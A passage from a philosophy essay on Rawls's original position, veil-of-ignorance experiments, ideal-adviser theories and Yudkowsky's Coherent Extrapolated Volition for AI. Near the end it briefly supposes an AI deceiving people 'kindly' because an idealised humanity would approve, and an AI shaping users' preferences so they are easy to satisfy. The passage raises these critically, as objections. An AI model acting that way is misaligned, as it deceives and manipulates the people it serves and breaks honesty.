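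Freeman knows that the argument is not a strict deduction. He also describes the original position more modestly, as a way of organising the relevant reasons. The rules of evidence in a criminal trial are a better comparison for this role. A judge may stop the jurors from hearing about a defendant's earlier convictions because they might give those convictions too much weight. The jurors must still decide whether they believe the witnesses, and another jury might decide differently. The rules make it less likely that the jurors convict the defendant for a bad reason, but they don't settle whether he is guilty.

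A device of this kind is useful but not essential. Freeman says we should treat the original position as essential until its opponents find a more persuasive argument for the principles that includes all the relevant reasons. A follower of Hume doesn't need a new argument, because she can use every reason Rawls gives, such as the danger that badly paid workers will withdraw from public life, and leave out the parties. To show that she had lost something, Freeman would need to identify a reason that supports the principles only when imaginary people act on it.

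### How the veil changes the result

If the argument depends so much on the conditions of the choice, it matters how we select them. Lyons (1974), in *The Nature of the Contract Argument*, distinguishes two arguments in Rawls's book. The coherence argument supports the principles by showing that they fit our considered moral judgements. Lyons suspects that it is circular, because we start from our present attitudes and arrive at principles that express them. The contract argument seemed to avoid this problem, since the parties consult only their own interests and general facts. But Rawls adjusts the conditions until the result agrees with our judgements, so Lyons suggests that the contract argument may be only a special branch of the coherence argument.

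An example shows how much depends on the conditions. Nine tenths of a country's people share a religion and would like the state to ban the worship of the remaining tenth. The ban would bring them nothing except the satisfaction of seeing it enforced. Suppose the utilities are as follows:

| Law | Majority (90%) | Minority (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 10 | 2 | 9.2 |
| Toleration | 8 | 9 | 8.1 |

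Behind a thin veil, Harsanyi's observer chooses the ban because it gives higher average utility. A party behind a thick veil can compare the two policies only by the primary goods they provide. The ban takes religious liberty away from the minority and gives nobody else more liberty, opportunity or income. Toleration is therefore at least as good for her whoever she is, and better if she belongs to the minority. She would choose it whether she followed maximin, expected utility or Lara Buchak's rule.

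Both choosers are rational, and neither can favour herself. If we prefer the thick veil here, it is because we think the majority's wish to suppress other people's worship should not count. A utilitarian could also reach toleration by telling the chooser behind the thin veil to ignore that wish, but this too would morally restrict what she may consider. Now suppose, with the same figures, that the minority rings loud bells at four in the morning and the majority wants to ban the bells so it can sleep. Most people would let that desire count, so our different reaction must come from what we think of the desires.

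According to an earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the constraints on the choosers contain the "specifically moral elements" of such arguments. Rawls would not deny this, since he says that different descriptions of the circumstances lead to different principles, and he offers reasons for his own. Lyons replies that these reasons rely on fairness and impartiality, which a moral sceptic could still ask Rawls to justify, and that other conceptions of a fair procedure may be possible.

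### Testing and rigging

Lyons thinks the contract argument rests entirely on an idea Rawls calls pure procedural justice. When we have no independent standard for the right result, a fair procedure makes the result fair. For instance, if there is too little medicine in an epidemic and everyone has an equal claim to it, we might draw lots. But if we changed the rules and drew again whenever we disliked the winner, the lottery would no longer decide who gets the medicine. Rawls seems to do the same when he adjusts the original position to suit our judgements about justice.

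Rawls can answer that only the parties in the original position lack an independent standard of justice. You and I have convictions about slavery and religious persecution, and we may use them to judge whether we have described a fair procedure. This makes his theory consistent, but it also means that the procedure is not our only source of justification. If the procedure permitted slavery, we would conclude that something was wrong with it.

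Such an adjustment is a test, rather than a way of rigging the result, if we have a reason for it apart from the result. Rawls says that each condition should be natural and plausible by itself. One of his two solutions to the problem of saving for later generations was to make the parties care about their descendants, although they otherwise take no interest in one another. It is hard to see why he would make this exception if he didn't need it. The other solution requires the parties to choose a savings principle they would want earlier generations to have followed. This extends a reason we already had for the veil, that nobody should tailor principles to her own position.

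By the same standard, Rawls was justified in adding sex to the list of things the parties don't know, because the reasons for hiding their race and class apply equally well to sex. But suppose a believer in the country with the proposed ban lets the parties know which religion most people follow, because otherwise they would choose toleration. If he can give no other reason, he is only restating what he wanted in a roundabout way.

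A test must also be able to show us that our judgements are wrong, which it could never do if we changed the conditions every time they led to an unwelcome principle. Rawls allows for our judgements to be corrected in this way, and he uses his firmest judgements to support conditions that he then applies to the distribution of wealth. The argument has a circular shape, but someone can still learn from it, because she may start out certain about toleration and undecided about taxes.

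Lyons challenges Rawls's principles with the case of a society that has freely and unanimously adopted equal shares. Its members learn that some inequalities would make everyone better off, but they unanimously decide to stay equal. They may be irrational in terms of self-interest, but Lyons sees little reason to call their institutions unjust. He notes that Rawls would call the institutions just throughout, though not the best just arrangement. This seems to concede little to Lyons's judgement, since the difference principle requires such inequalities rather than merely permitting them.

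Dworkin asks why we should give up a conviction just because it doesn't fit our principles. If convictions were observations of moral facts, giving one up for this reason would be "cooking the evidence", as if a naturalist had rubbed out footprints that didn't match the animal he was describing. Dworkin prefers to compare us with a judge who must construct a consistent set of principles from earlier cases. An official might think that a successful murderer deserves a heavier punishment than someone who tried and failed, and also that guilt depends only on what a person intended. If she cannot reconcile these convictions, Dworkin thinks she should give one up for now, because it is unfair to exercise power over people without a consistent public theory to explain it.

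This is a good reason for an official who has to pass sentence. It is less convincing for someone who is only deciding what to believe, since she could keep both convictions and admit that she doesn't yet know how they fit together. It also won't persuade the sceptic Lyons has in mind, because Dworkin bases the demand for consistency on fairness.

### Cohen on justice and regulation

G. A. Cohen argued that even a well-designed original position would not give us fundamental principles of justice. In *G. A. Cohen's critique of the original position*, Estlund (2016) examines Cohen's arguments and tentatively defends Rawls against them.

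Cohen's more abstract argument is that whenever a principle depends on facts, a deeper principle that doesn't depend on them explains why they matter. For example, hitting people is wrong partly because it hurts, but that fact matters only because hurting people is wrong, which would be true even if hitting were painless. Since Rawls's parties rely partly on facts about human psychology to choose their principles, Cohen concludes that those principles cannot be fundamental.

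Estlund answers that Rawls could accept a deeper principle of this kind, namely that institutions ought to satisfy whatever principles the parties would choose, given whatever the facts are. This principle doesn't depend on any particular facts, and, as Cohen acknowledged, it leaves the content of Rawls's two principles unchanged. Cohen's argument therefore shows at most that Rawls's principles are not the deepest ones, not that they are mistaken. However, the deeper principle is the same moral claim that Freeman's analogy left undefended.

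In his other argument, Cohen distinguishes principles of justice from rules of regulation, such as tax laws. We adopt rules of regulation for many reasons, including justice, cost and stability. In his view, we consult principles of justice when we decide which rules to have, but we don't adopt the principles themselves. The parties choose principles by asking how well people would do under them, so they are bound to take cost and stability into account. Cohen concludes that we could learn from their choice how to regulate a society, but not what justice is.

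Cohen illustrates this with tax brackets. Suppose that people who earn up to 50,000 dollars pay 20 per cent of their income, and people who earn more pay 30 per cent of all of it. Ana, who earns exactly 50,000, pays 10,000. Ben, who earns one dollar more, pays just over 15,000. This seems unfair to Ben, but the parties might accept it if a finer scale cost too much to administer. Estlund replies that Rawls's principles don't apply to tax rates directly, and that a rate is just if legislators set it within just institutions while trying to keep them just. He admits that some readers will still share Cohen's intuition that the rate itself is unfair.

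Cohen also considers public compensation for storm damage. Full compensation would tempt some people to neglect their houses at the expense of careful neighbours. The state could reduce this unfairness by making everyone pay the first 200 dollars of repairs. Investigating how carefully each owner had prepared would be fairer but very expensive. Cohen thinks the parties would choose the 200-dollar rule if investigations cost enough, even though investigating would be more just.

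According to Estlund, Cohen cannot simply assume that inequalities are just only when people are responsible for them, because that is part of what he and Rawls disagree about. Nor is it obvious that cost is irrelevant to justice. Justice might be the right balance between cost and fairness between neighbours, rather than one of the things being balanced. People often say that something would be fairer but too expensive, and Cohen can explain this more easily than Rawls can. But if the money for the investigations would otherwise have raised the lowest incomes, the lowest earners could complain that spending it on inspectors was unjust.

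Estlund also corrects the suggestion that Rawls confuses justice with the best rules for an actual society. The parties assume full compliance, which no actual society has. That assumption does not fully protect Rawls from another objection, which Estlund finds only hinted at in Cohen. If the parties reject an arrangement as impractical when only people's selfishness or bigotry makes it so, they seem to adapt justice to those vices.

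Suppose the figures for B are incomes, and people in group 3 get 50 because they would work less for 40. If they were willing to work just as hard for 40, everyone could have 40, and group 1 would gain 10. The difference principle still permits B if the only alternative is that group 3 works less and group 1 falls below 30. Estlund suggests that Rawls could reply that full compliance already excludes violations of justice, and that other failings do not make the result less just. But whether the demand for 50 violates a principle of justice depends on which principles the parties choose, and they take the demand as given when they choose. We would have to decide for them whether the demand is a fact about human beings, like the need for sleep, or something people in a just society would not do.

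## Using idealised choice to specify values

A hospital that may run out of ventilators needs a rule for deciding who gets the last one. Its ethics committee could ask which rule patients would choose if they didn't know who they were, or which rule a fully informed person would recommend. Either question could serve at least six purposes, and an answer good enough for one may be useless for another.

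| Use | What the committee wants to know | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting bias | Do I favour this rule because of my own age? | My age is not a good reason for favouring it |
| Drawing out commitments | What follows from things I already believe? | I accept every premise, including the method of choosing |
| Choosing from a shortlist | Which of these rules is best? | The best rule, or one close to it, is on the list |
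| Generating new values | What would we care about if we had heard every argument? | Someone can predict how people's aims would change |
| Conferring legitimacy | May we enforce the rule because people would have chosen it? | A choice that nobody made can give the hospital authority |
| Replacing consultation | Can we do without asking the patients? | Patients could tell us nothing new and have no right to a say |

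### The hospital dilemma

In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) applied a veil of ignorance to single moral problems instead of whole societies. They ran seven experiments, four of them preregistered, with 6,261 participants in total. In one problem, a doctor can take oxygen from a patient already in the hospital to save nine earthquake victims who are about to arrive.

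Participants in the veil group first imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the ten people, and said what, for purely selfish reasons, they would want the doctor to do. They then read the ordinary version of the problem and judged whether taking the oxygen would be morally acceptable. They were more likely to find it acceptable than a control group that judged only the ordinary version. The same exercise made people more likely to approve of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five others, and more likely to give real money to the more effective of two charities.

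The exercise involves arithmetic and imagining other people's situations, so either might have caused the change. Huang, Greene and Bazerman tested this in an experiment that asked 735 people about a self-driving car that can either hit nine pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. The veil group imagined having a one in ten chance of being the passenger. The control group did the same exercise with a nine in ten chance, and was later less in favour of swerving than the veil group. The reversed odds may have pushed the control group against swerving, but in other experiments the veil group also differed from people who had done no exercise.

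In the hospital dilemma, the veil question becomes a comparison of survival chances. If the doctor takes the oxygen, nine of the ten people live, so someone equally likely to be any of them has a 90 per cent chance of surviving. If the doctor leaves it, her chance is 10 per cent. Some egalitarian philosophers would toss a coin between a larger and a smaller group, according to *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about rationing intensive care for newborn babies. An overwhelming majority of its respondents disagreed and chose to send a lifeboat to save five people instead of one. Tossing a coin for the oxygen would give the person behind the veil a 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 10 = 50 per cent chance, so she still prefers that the doctor take it.

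She never has to ask whether the single patient was entitled to an equal chance. It also makes no difference to her that he already has the oxygen. If nobody were using it yet and all ten people arrived together, her chances would still be 90 and 10 per cent, and she would give the same answer. Yet many people who would gladly send unused oxygen to the nine would hesitate to disconnect a patient. They may be thinking of his prior claim, the doctor's promise to treat him, or the difference between killing someone and failing to save him, none of which changes her chances.

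We can restore part of it by describing the choice more fully. Suppose a town expects one such earthquake in the next ten years. If the hospital takes the oxygen, nine people survive instead of one, a gain of eight lives. But if people know that the hospital may disconnect them, some ill people will stay at home. If ten of them die as a result, the policy causes two more deaths than it prevents, and a chooser equally likely to be anyone in the town would reject it.

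This protects the patient only because protecting him saves lives. Someone who thinks he has a right to the oxygen, even if giving it to others would save more lives, has to argue for that outside the veil. She might say that the hospital took on a duty to him when it admitted him, and that it may not break this duty in order to help a larger number of strangers. Her opponent might answer that the hospital promised treatment only while supplies lasted. They agree about the survival chances but disagree about what the hospital owes people.

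Greene, Huang and Bazerman (2022), in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that their findings further support consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. The selfish choice behind the veil can't provide this support, because people who have an equal chance of being anyone affected, and are asked about their own survival, will almost automatically choose to save the larger number. The moral judgements participants made afterwards are better evidence. By then, they had read that the patient was already in the hospital, and they were free to object on his behalf. That more of them approved suggests they found the exercise relevant to the moral question. But a critic can reply that the exercise directed their attention to the numbers.

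### Bias and commitments

*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021), a later study by some of the same psychologists, provides the best evidence that a veil can expose bias. The researchers asked Americans about the last ventilator in a hospital. Staff are already preparing a 65-year-old man for it, and a 25-year-old arrived moments after him. Whichever patient gets the ventilator will live to 80. The veil group imagined a 50 per cent chance of being each patient before judging whether the doctor could give it to the younger one.

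The exercise made people more in favour of saving the younger patient, both in the first study of 414 people and in a replication with 1,276. Older participants changed most. Without the exercise they tended to oppose favouring the young, and after it they tended to support doing so. Huang and colleagues conclude that the exercise eliminated a self-serving bias.

This reading is sensible, and a committee of people in their sixties would do well to try the exercise before adopting "first come, first served". If a member's opinion changes when she ignores her age, and she can't say why her age should matter, she has a reason to distrust her first opinion. However, the experiment measures only a change of opinion, and showing that the earlier opinion was biased requires a moral argument. An older participant may oppose the policy because she has noticed how readily younger people dismiss the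 years after 65. She would then have learned something from being older, and ignoring her age would make her judgement worse.

A veil also leaves in place any bias that doesn't depend on who one is. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* argues that biases about uncertain risks influence both what people choose in Rawls's thought experiment and the moral intuitions they would use to check the result. If nearly everyone underestimates a danger, hiding the committee members' ages will not help, and they would do better to consult an epidemiologist.

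Drawing out commitments requires less evidence about other people. Suppose a committee member believes both that the hospital should treat every year of life as equally valuable and that it should serve whoever comes first. Behind the veil, giving the ventilator to the older patient offers an expected 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 further years, and giving it to the younger offers 0.5 × 55 = 27.5. She may not have noticed how much her two beliefs conflict if the older patient arrives first. She can check the calculation herself without being told what to value.

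But she still has to deliberate about which belief to revise. She may conclude that years of life matter less than she thought, or that a queue is a fair way to treat strangers even when it wastes years. She may also doubt the method, since wanting something for herself doesn't show that she is entitled to it.

### Choosing from a shortlist

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, suggested in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that people might choose principles for AI systems from behind a veil of ignorance. He wanted a fair way to choose when people disagree about morality, and he also considered finding values that different traditions share and using collective methods such as voting. One advantage of choosing principles is that the public can understand and debate them more easily than a large collection of verdicts on individual cases.

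In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, including Gabriel, based five experiments on this suggestion. They recruited 2,508 people living in the United Kingdom and kept 2,101 who had understood the instructions. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for money, on fields that ranged from poor to rich. The participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow in helping the group. It could either collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players on the rich fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. People in the veil condition chose before they learned which field they had.

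The studies measured the effect as an odds ratio. If 40 out of 100 people who know their field choose to help the disadvantaged, the odds are 40 to 60. An odds ratio of 2.6 would raise the number who choose to help to about 63 out of 100.

| Study | Recruited | What was different | Odds ratio for helping the disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 |
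| 3 | 891 | Participants harvested in a real-time game | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | The principles had only the labels A and B | No significant difference |

The smaller studies are imprecise, and in the first the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 38. The larger ones show a moderate effect. The veil shifted choices towards the worst off in the tree game and towards the larger number in the hospital case, but these results don't conflict. In the hospital, somebody dies whatever the doctor does, so a chooser who cares most about the worst outcome has no reason to prefer either option. In the tree game, the worst-off player's harvest depends on which principle is chosen.

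Weidinger and colleagues think that the veil made people consider fairness. When participants explained their choices in the first study, references to fairness accounted for about 51 per cent of the variation in what the veil group chose, and attitudes to risk for only 6.5 per cent. But participants gave these explanations after choosing, and someone who has just helped the disadvantaged will naturally call it fair. In the fourth study, the veil still made people more likely to help the disadvantaged players when they knew these players were bots, which have no claim to a fair share. Participants may instead have been responding to the words "most disadvantaged", or insuring themselves against being given a bad field. When the fifth study removed those words, the effect was no longer significant, although people behind the veil still mentioned fairness more often.

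After the game, the experimenters moved each participant to a random field and asked which principle they would want in another, hypothetical round. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged and now had a selfish reason to switch, 66 per cent of the veil group kept their principle, compared with 30 per cent of the control group. Among those who had chosen the largest harvest and now had a reason to switch, the figures were 29 per cent and 33 per cent. The veil therefore made only the choice to help the disadvantaged more stable. Weidinger and colleagues connect this with Rawls's reflective equilibrium, which demands much more than repeating a choice in a hypothetical round.

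A shortlist lets ordinary people compare a few clear principles in ten minutes, but they cannot choose a principle that isn't on it. Weidinger and colleagues offered only two principles, and they suggest testing others, such as equal benefits for everyone or a guaranteed minimum combined with maximisation. Most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's discussion groups had chosen a guaranteed minimum of that sort. A majority for one of two principles is therefore weak evidence that it is the best principle available. A committee can reduce this problem by letting people add principles to the list, but it would then be consulting them.

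### Ideal observers and advisers

A veil helps people choose by taking information away, but another tradition gives the imagined judge more information than any real person has. In 1952, the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if every ideal observer would approve of it. His observer knows all the non-moral facts and can picture them vividly. He is consistent, has no special interest in any particular person and no passions that would distort his judgement, and is otherwise a normal human being. Richard Brandt objected that two such observers might still react differently, for instance because of how they grew up. If they did, the act would not be right on Firth's definition, and the observers could not resolve their disagreement by learning more, since they already know all the non-moral facts.

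Peter Railton used a similar idea in 1986 to explain what is good for an individual. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk would be hard to digest. A fully informed version of Lonnie would want him to drink clear liquids instead, and Railton says this is what is good for him.

Railton makes the informed Lonnie an adviser, whose wishes are about what the actual Lonnie should want. This avoids the easy mistake of assuming that the actual person should want whatever the informed person would want for herself. If Ana is lost in the hills, a fully informed Ana would not want a map, since she would know the way, but she would want the lost Ana to have one. Railton also gave a similar account of moral rightness, based on what would be rational if one had full information and counted the interests of everyone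 affected equally.

Unlike a party in the original position, an adviser can tell someone that her aims are mistaken. The theory explains how this is possible without requiring that anything be good for her regardless of what she could come to care about, so it is the most promising way to use an idealised choice to generate new values. It works well for Lonnie because he already wants to feel better and lacks one fact about how to do so.

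Choosing between whole ways of life is harder. David Sobel argued in 1994 that no adviser could make the comparison fairly, and Connie Rosati developed the objection in 1995. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To compare two lives fairly, the adviser must know what each is like for the person living it.
2. Some lives are the way they are partly because the person doesn't know the alternatives. Sobel's example is an Amish person who has never learned what the outside world offers.
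3. An adviser who knows all the alternatives cannot experience that life as the Amish person does.
4. There is therefore no single viewpoint from which she can fairly compare it with a life in the city.

A defender could imagine the adviser living one life after another, with her memory erased each time, and regaining all the memories at the end. But she would then have to judge the lives from whatever viewpoint she had at that point. If she were sceptical, she might be embarrassed to remember years of untroubled faith, while if she were devout, she might consider them the best years of her life.

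Rosati traces the difficulty to the adviser's personality. If she is ambitious, she will see little value in a quiet life, and if we give her a different temperament, she will favour something else. If we give her no temperament at all, it isn't clear why she would prefer anything. And even if she could appreciate every possible life, she might differ so much from me that I would have no reason to take her advice. The academic and the financial adviser in Broome's example disagree about whose life is better, although neither is misinformed. They would probably still disagree if they had more information of the kind Sobel describes.

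One reply is that advice can be good without being perfect. People who have left a religious community often remember well what belonging was like, and a friend who is thinking of leaving would be foolish not to ask them. Sobel and Rosati need not deny this. They are arguing against the claim that perfect advice defines what is good for us, and if there is no perfect advice, we need another account of what the former members' advice approximates. A defender of that claim could then fall back on a weaker one, that one life is better for someone only if she would prefer it under every reasonable way of informing her. This gives a clear answer about Lonnie's milk and probably none about the Amish life. That seems acceptable to me, though it means the theory gives no guidance on some of the choices people most want help with.

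Rosati later suggested that the idealised conditions should be ones that the actual person would care about. Ana might accept advice from a version of herself who had read the lease, but reject it from one whose character had changed beyond recognition. This addresses the worry about authority better than adding more information does. The drawback is that the adviser's authority then depends on what Ana is like now.

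### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) extended the idea of an adviser to humankind as a whole. He asked what a superintelligent machine should do if its designers knew how to give it any goal. He proposed that it should work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It should then act on those wishes as far as they agreed. He preferred this to having the designers write down a few moral principles, since they might pick the wrong ones.

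He starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but in an ordinary sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky calls the latter his volition. For harder questions, the machine has to predict how Fred would change as he learned and reflected, and Yudkowsky names three ways in which the prediction can go wrong:

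- Spread: Fred might come to want several different things, and nobody can predict which.
- Muddle: Fred's wishes contradict one another. He would complain if he got a banana and also if he didn't.
- Distance: the result is hard to explain to the present Fred. At a short distance he would readily agree, and at a long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

The machine considers how strongly and clearly people want something as well as how many want it, so a strong and settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent. It should also need much better evidence to bring something about than to prevent it. If people in the distant future would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons no one alive can understand, the machine should not make people eat cheesecake, though it might stop them from destroying all of it. Where humanity's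 wishes are too chaotic to predict, it should call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

Some of this answers Sobel and Rosati. Yudkowsky accepts that Fred could develop into several people who would want different things, and wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of them. He treats both as reasons for the machine to do less, which may leave it doing very little. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a critical forum post, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist absorbed in a mathematical puzzle. If people's aims depend this much on what they know and how they live, extending everyone's knowledge may increase their differences. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives not wanting to be turned into paperclips as an example of something nearly everyone would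 still agree on. It also presents the proposal as suitable only for designers who are extremely confident that they can give a machine a complicated goal.

Under the proposal, the machine should predict what people would decide by arguing together, not what each would decide alone, because people change their minds by talking to one another. The prediction is meant to include arguments that nobody has thought of yet. The proposal also treats some questions as having no answer until people decide them, and the machine should leave these open and wait. This gives deliberation a larger role than most theories of ideal advisers do. But the people whose arguments the machine predicts don't hear the reasons, so their own aims stay the same while the machine acts on the aims they would have had after arguing.

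Yudkowsky sees the danger in ordinary life. He writes that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should leave it at that, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering for someone's own good. He thinks a machine calls for different precautions. It might predict better than a friend does, but if its prediction were a long distance from Fred's present self, Fred could not tell whether it was better, because he would not understand the result. Being more cautious about acting than about preventing reduces this danger but does not remove it.

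Critics have also disputed the idea that humanity has a hidden common goal for AI to discover. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) finds this framing not very useful. It discusses a story in which religious fundamentalists and an atheist eventually accept one another's arguments and turn out to want the same thing. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint, and prefers to aim for a messier collection of people pursuing different goals. Yudkowsky could reply that he never assumed agreement, since his machine would stop if it found none, but a stopped machine would be little help to people who have to live together while they disagree.

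*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) accepts the idea of an improved target but objects that Yudkowsky's proposal has no standard other than what people would want. If the machine concluded that an idealised humanity would approve of some kindly deception, it would deceive us. The paper proposes minimum requirements of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that no predicted wish may override, and leaves everything else to a plurality of values. It compares these requirements to Rawls's primary goods because almost any goal depends on them.

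Kis doubted that more income helps everyone whatever their aims, and the same doubt applies to honesty. A doctor might think a frightened patient is better off not hearing the odds tonight. More importantly, if honesty is useful for almost any goal, people should usually want it, but that doesn't rule out justified exceptions. The paper grants that the case for honesty from its usefulness is not guaranteed to hold, yet makes honesty binding anyway. That may well be wise, but it is a moral decision that can't be derived from what every chooser needs.

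A further problem arises if people talk to the AI system while it is finding out what they want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form many of their preferences through such interactions, and that satisfying these preferences does not respect a person if the system has shaped them to be easy to satisfy. Suppose the committee asks an AI system what patients would want after careful thought, and patients then discuss the question with the same system. If they come to agree with its prediction, it may have predicted well or it may have persuaded them. To tell which, one would have to know how they would have reasoned without it.

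### Legitimacy and the need to ask

The two remaining uses rely most heavily on an imagined choice. A hypothetical agreement doesn't bind anyone as an actual one does, so the committee cannot tell a 65-year-old that he agreed behind a veil of ignorance to give up his ventilator. The best case for legitimacy is more limited. A public hospital uses power over people who disagree about ethics, and it should be able to offer each of them a reason that doesn't depend on the committee members' own position or faith. The committee has such a reason if it can show that people would accept its rule if they didn't know their own age or health. Weidinger and colleagues make a comparable claim for principles that people continue to endorse when doing so is to their disadvantage.

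This supports the content of the rule, but it doesn't show that this committee has the right to impose it. Two hospitals could adopt incompatible rules and defend both with equally careful thought experiments. Patients would still need to know who appointed the committees, how to appeal, and how to have the rules changed.

When the people concerned can't be asked, as with an unconscious patient or future generations, an imagined choice is often the best substitute available. Evidence about a patient should still come from her own life where possible, because a chooser who might be anyone wouldn't know, for example, that she refused the same treatment last year.

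When people can speak, the case for relying on a prediction instead is much weaker, because the prediction must already contain whatever they would have said, including things the person making it has never thought about. Habermas makes actual discourse a condition of a norm's validity, but the risk that a prediction will miss something does not depend on accepting his view. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that fixing an AI system's values in advance is often adequate for a limited tool under outside supervision, but not for an autonomous system whose actions change the world for which people wrote the specification. It recommends specifications that stay open to revision. Yudkowsky similarly wanted the rules to change if people screamed, or if the machine predicted that they would, though an actual scream can also reveal an objection that the machine failed to predict.

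The ventilator rule needs revising in the same way. Suppose the committee publishes a draft that gives each ventilator to the patient who would gain the most years. Its members tested the rule behind a veil of ignorance by imagining that they could be either a 65-year-old or a 25-year-old patient. A woman who uses her own ventilator at home then writes to ask whether the hospital would take it from her if she came in with pneumonia. The committee hadn't considered patients who bring their own ventilators.
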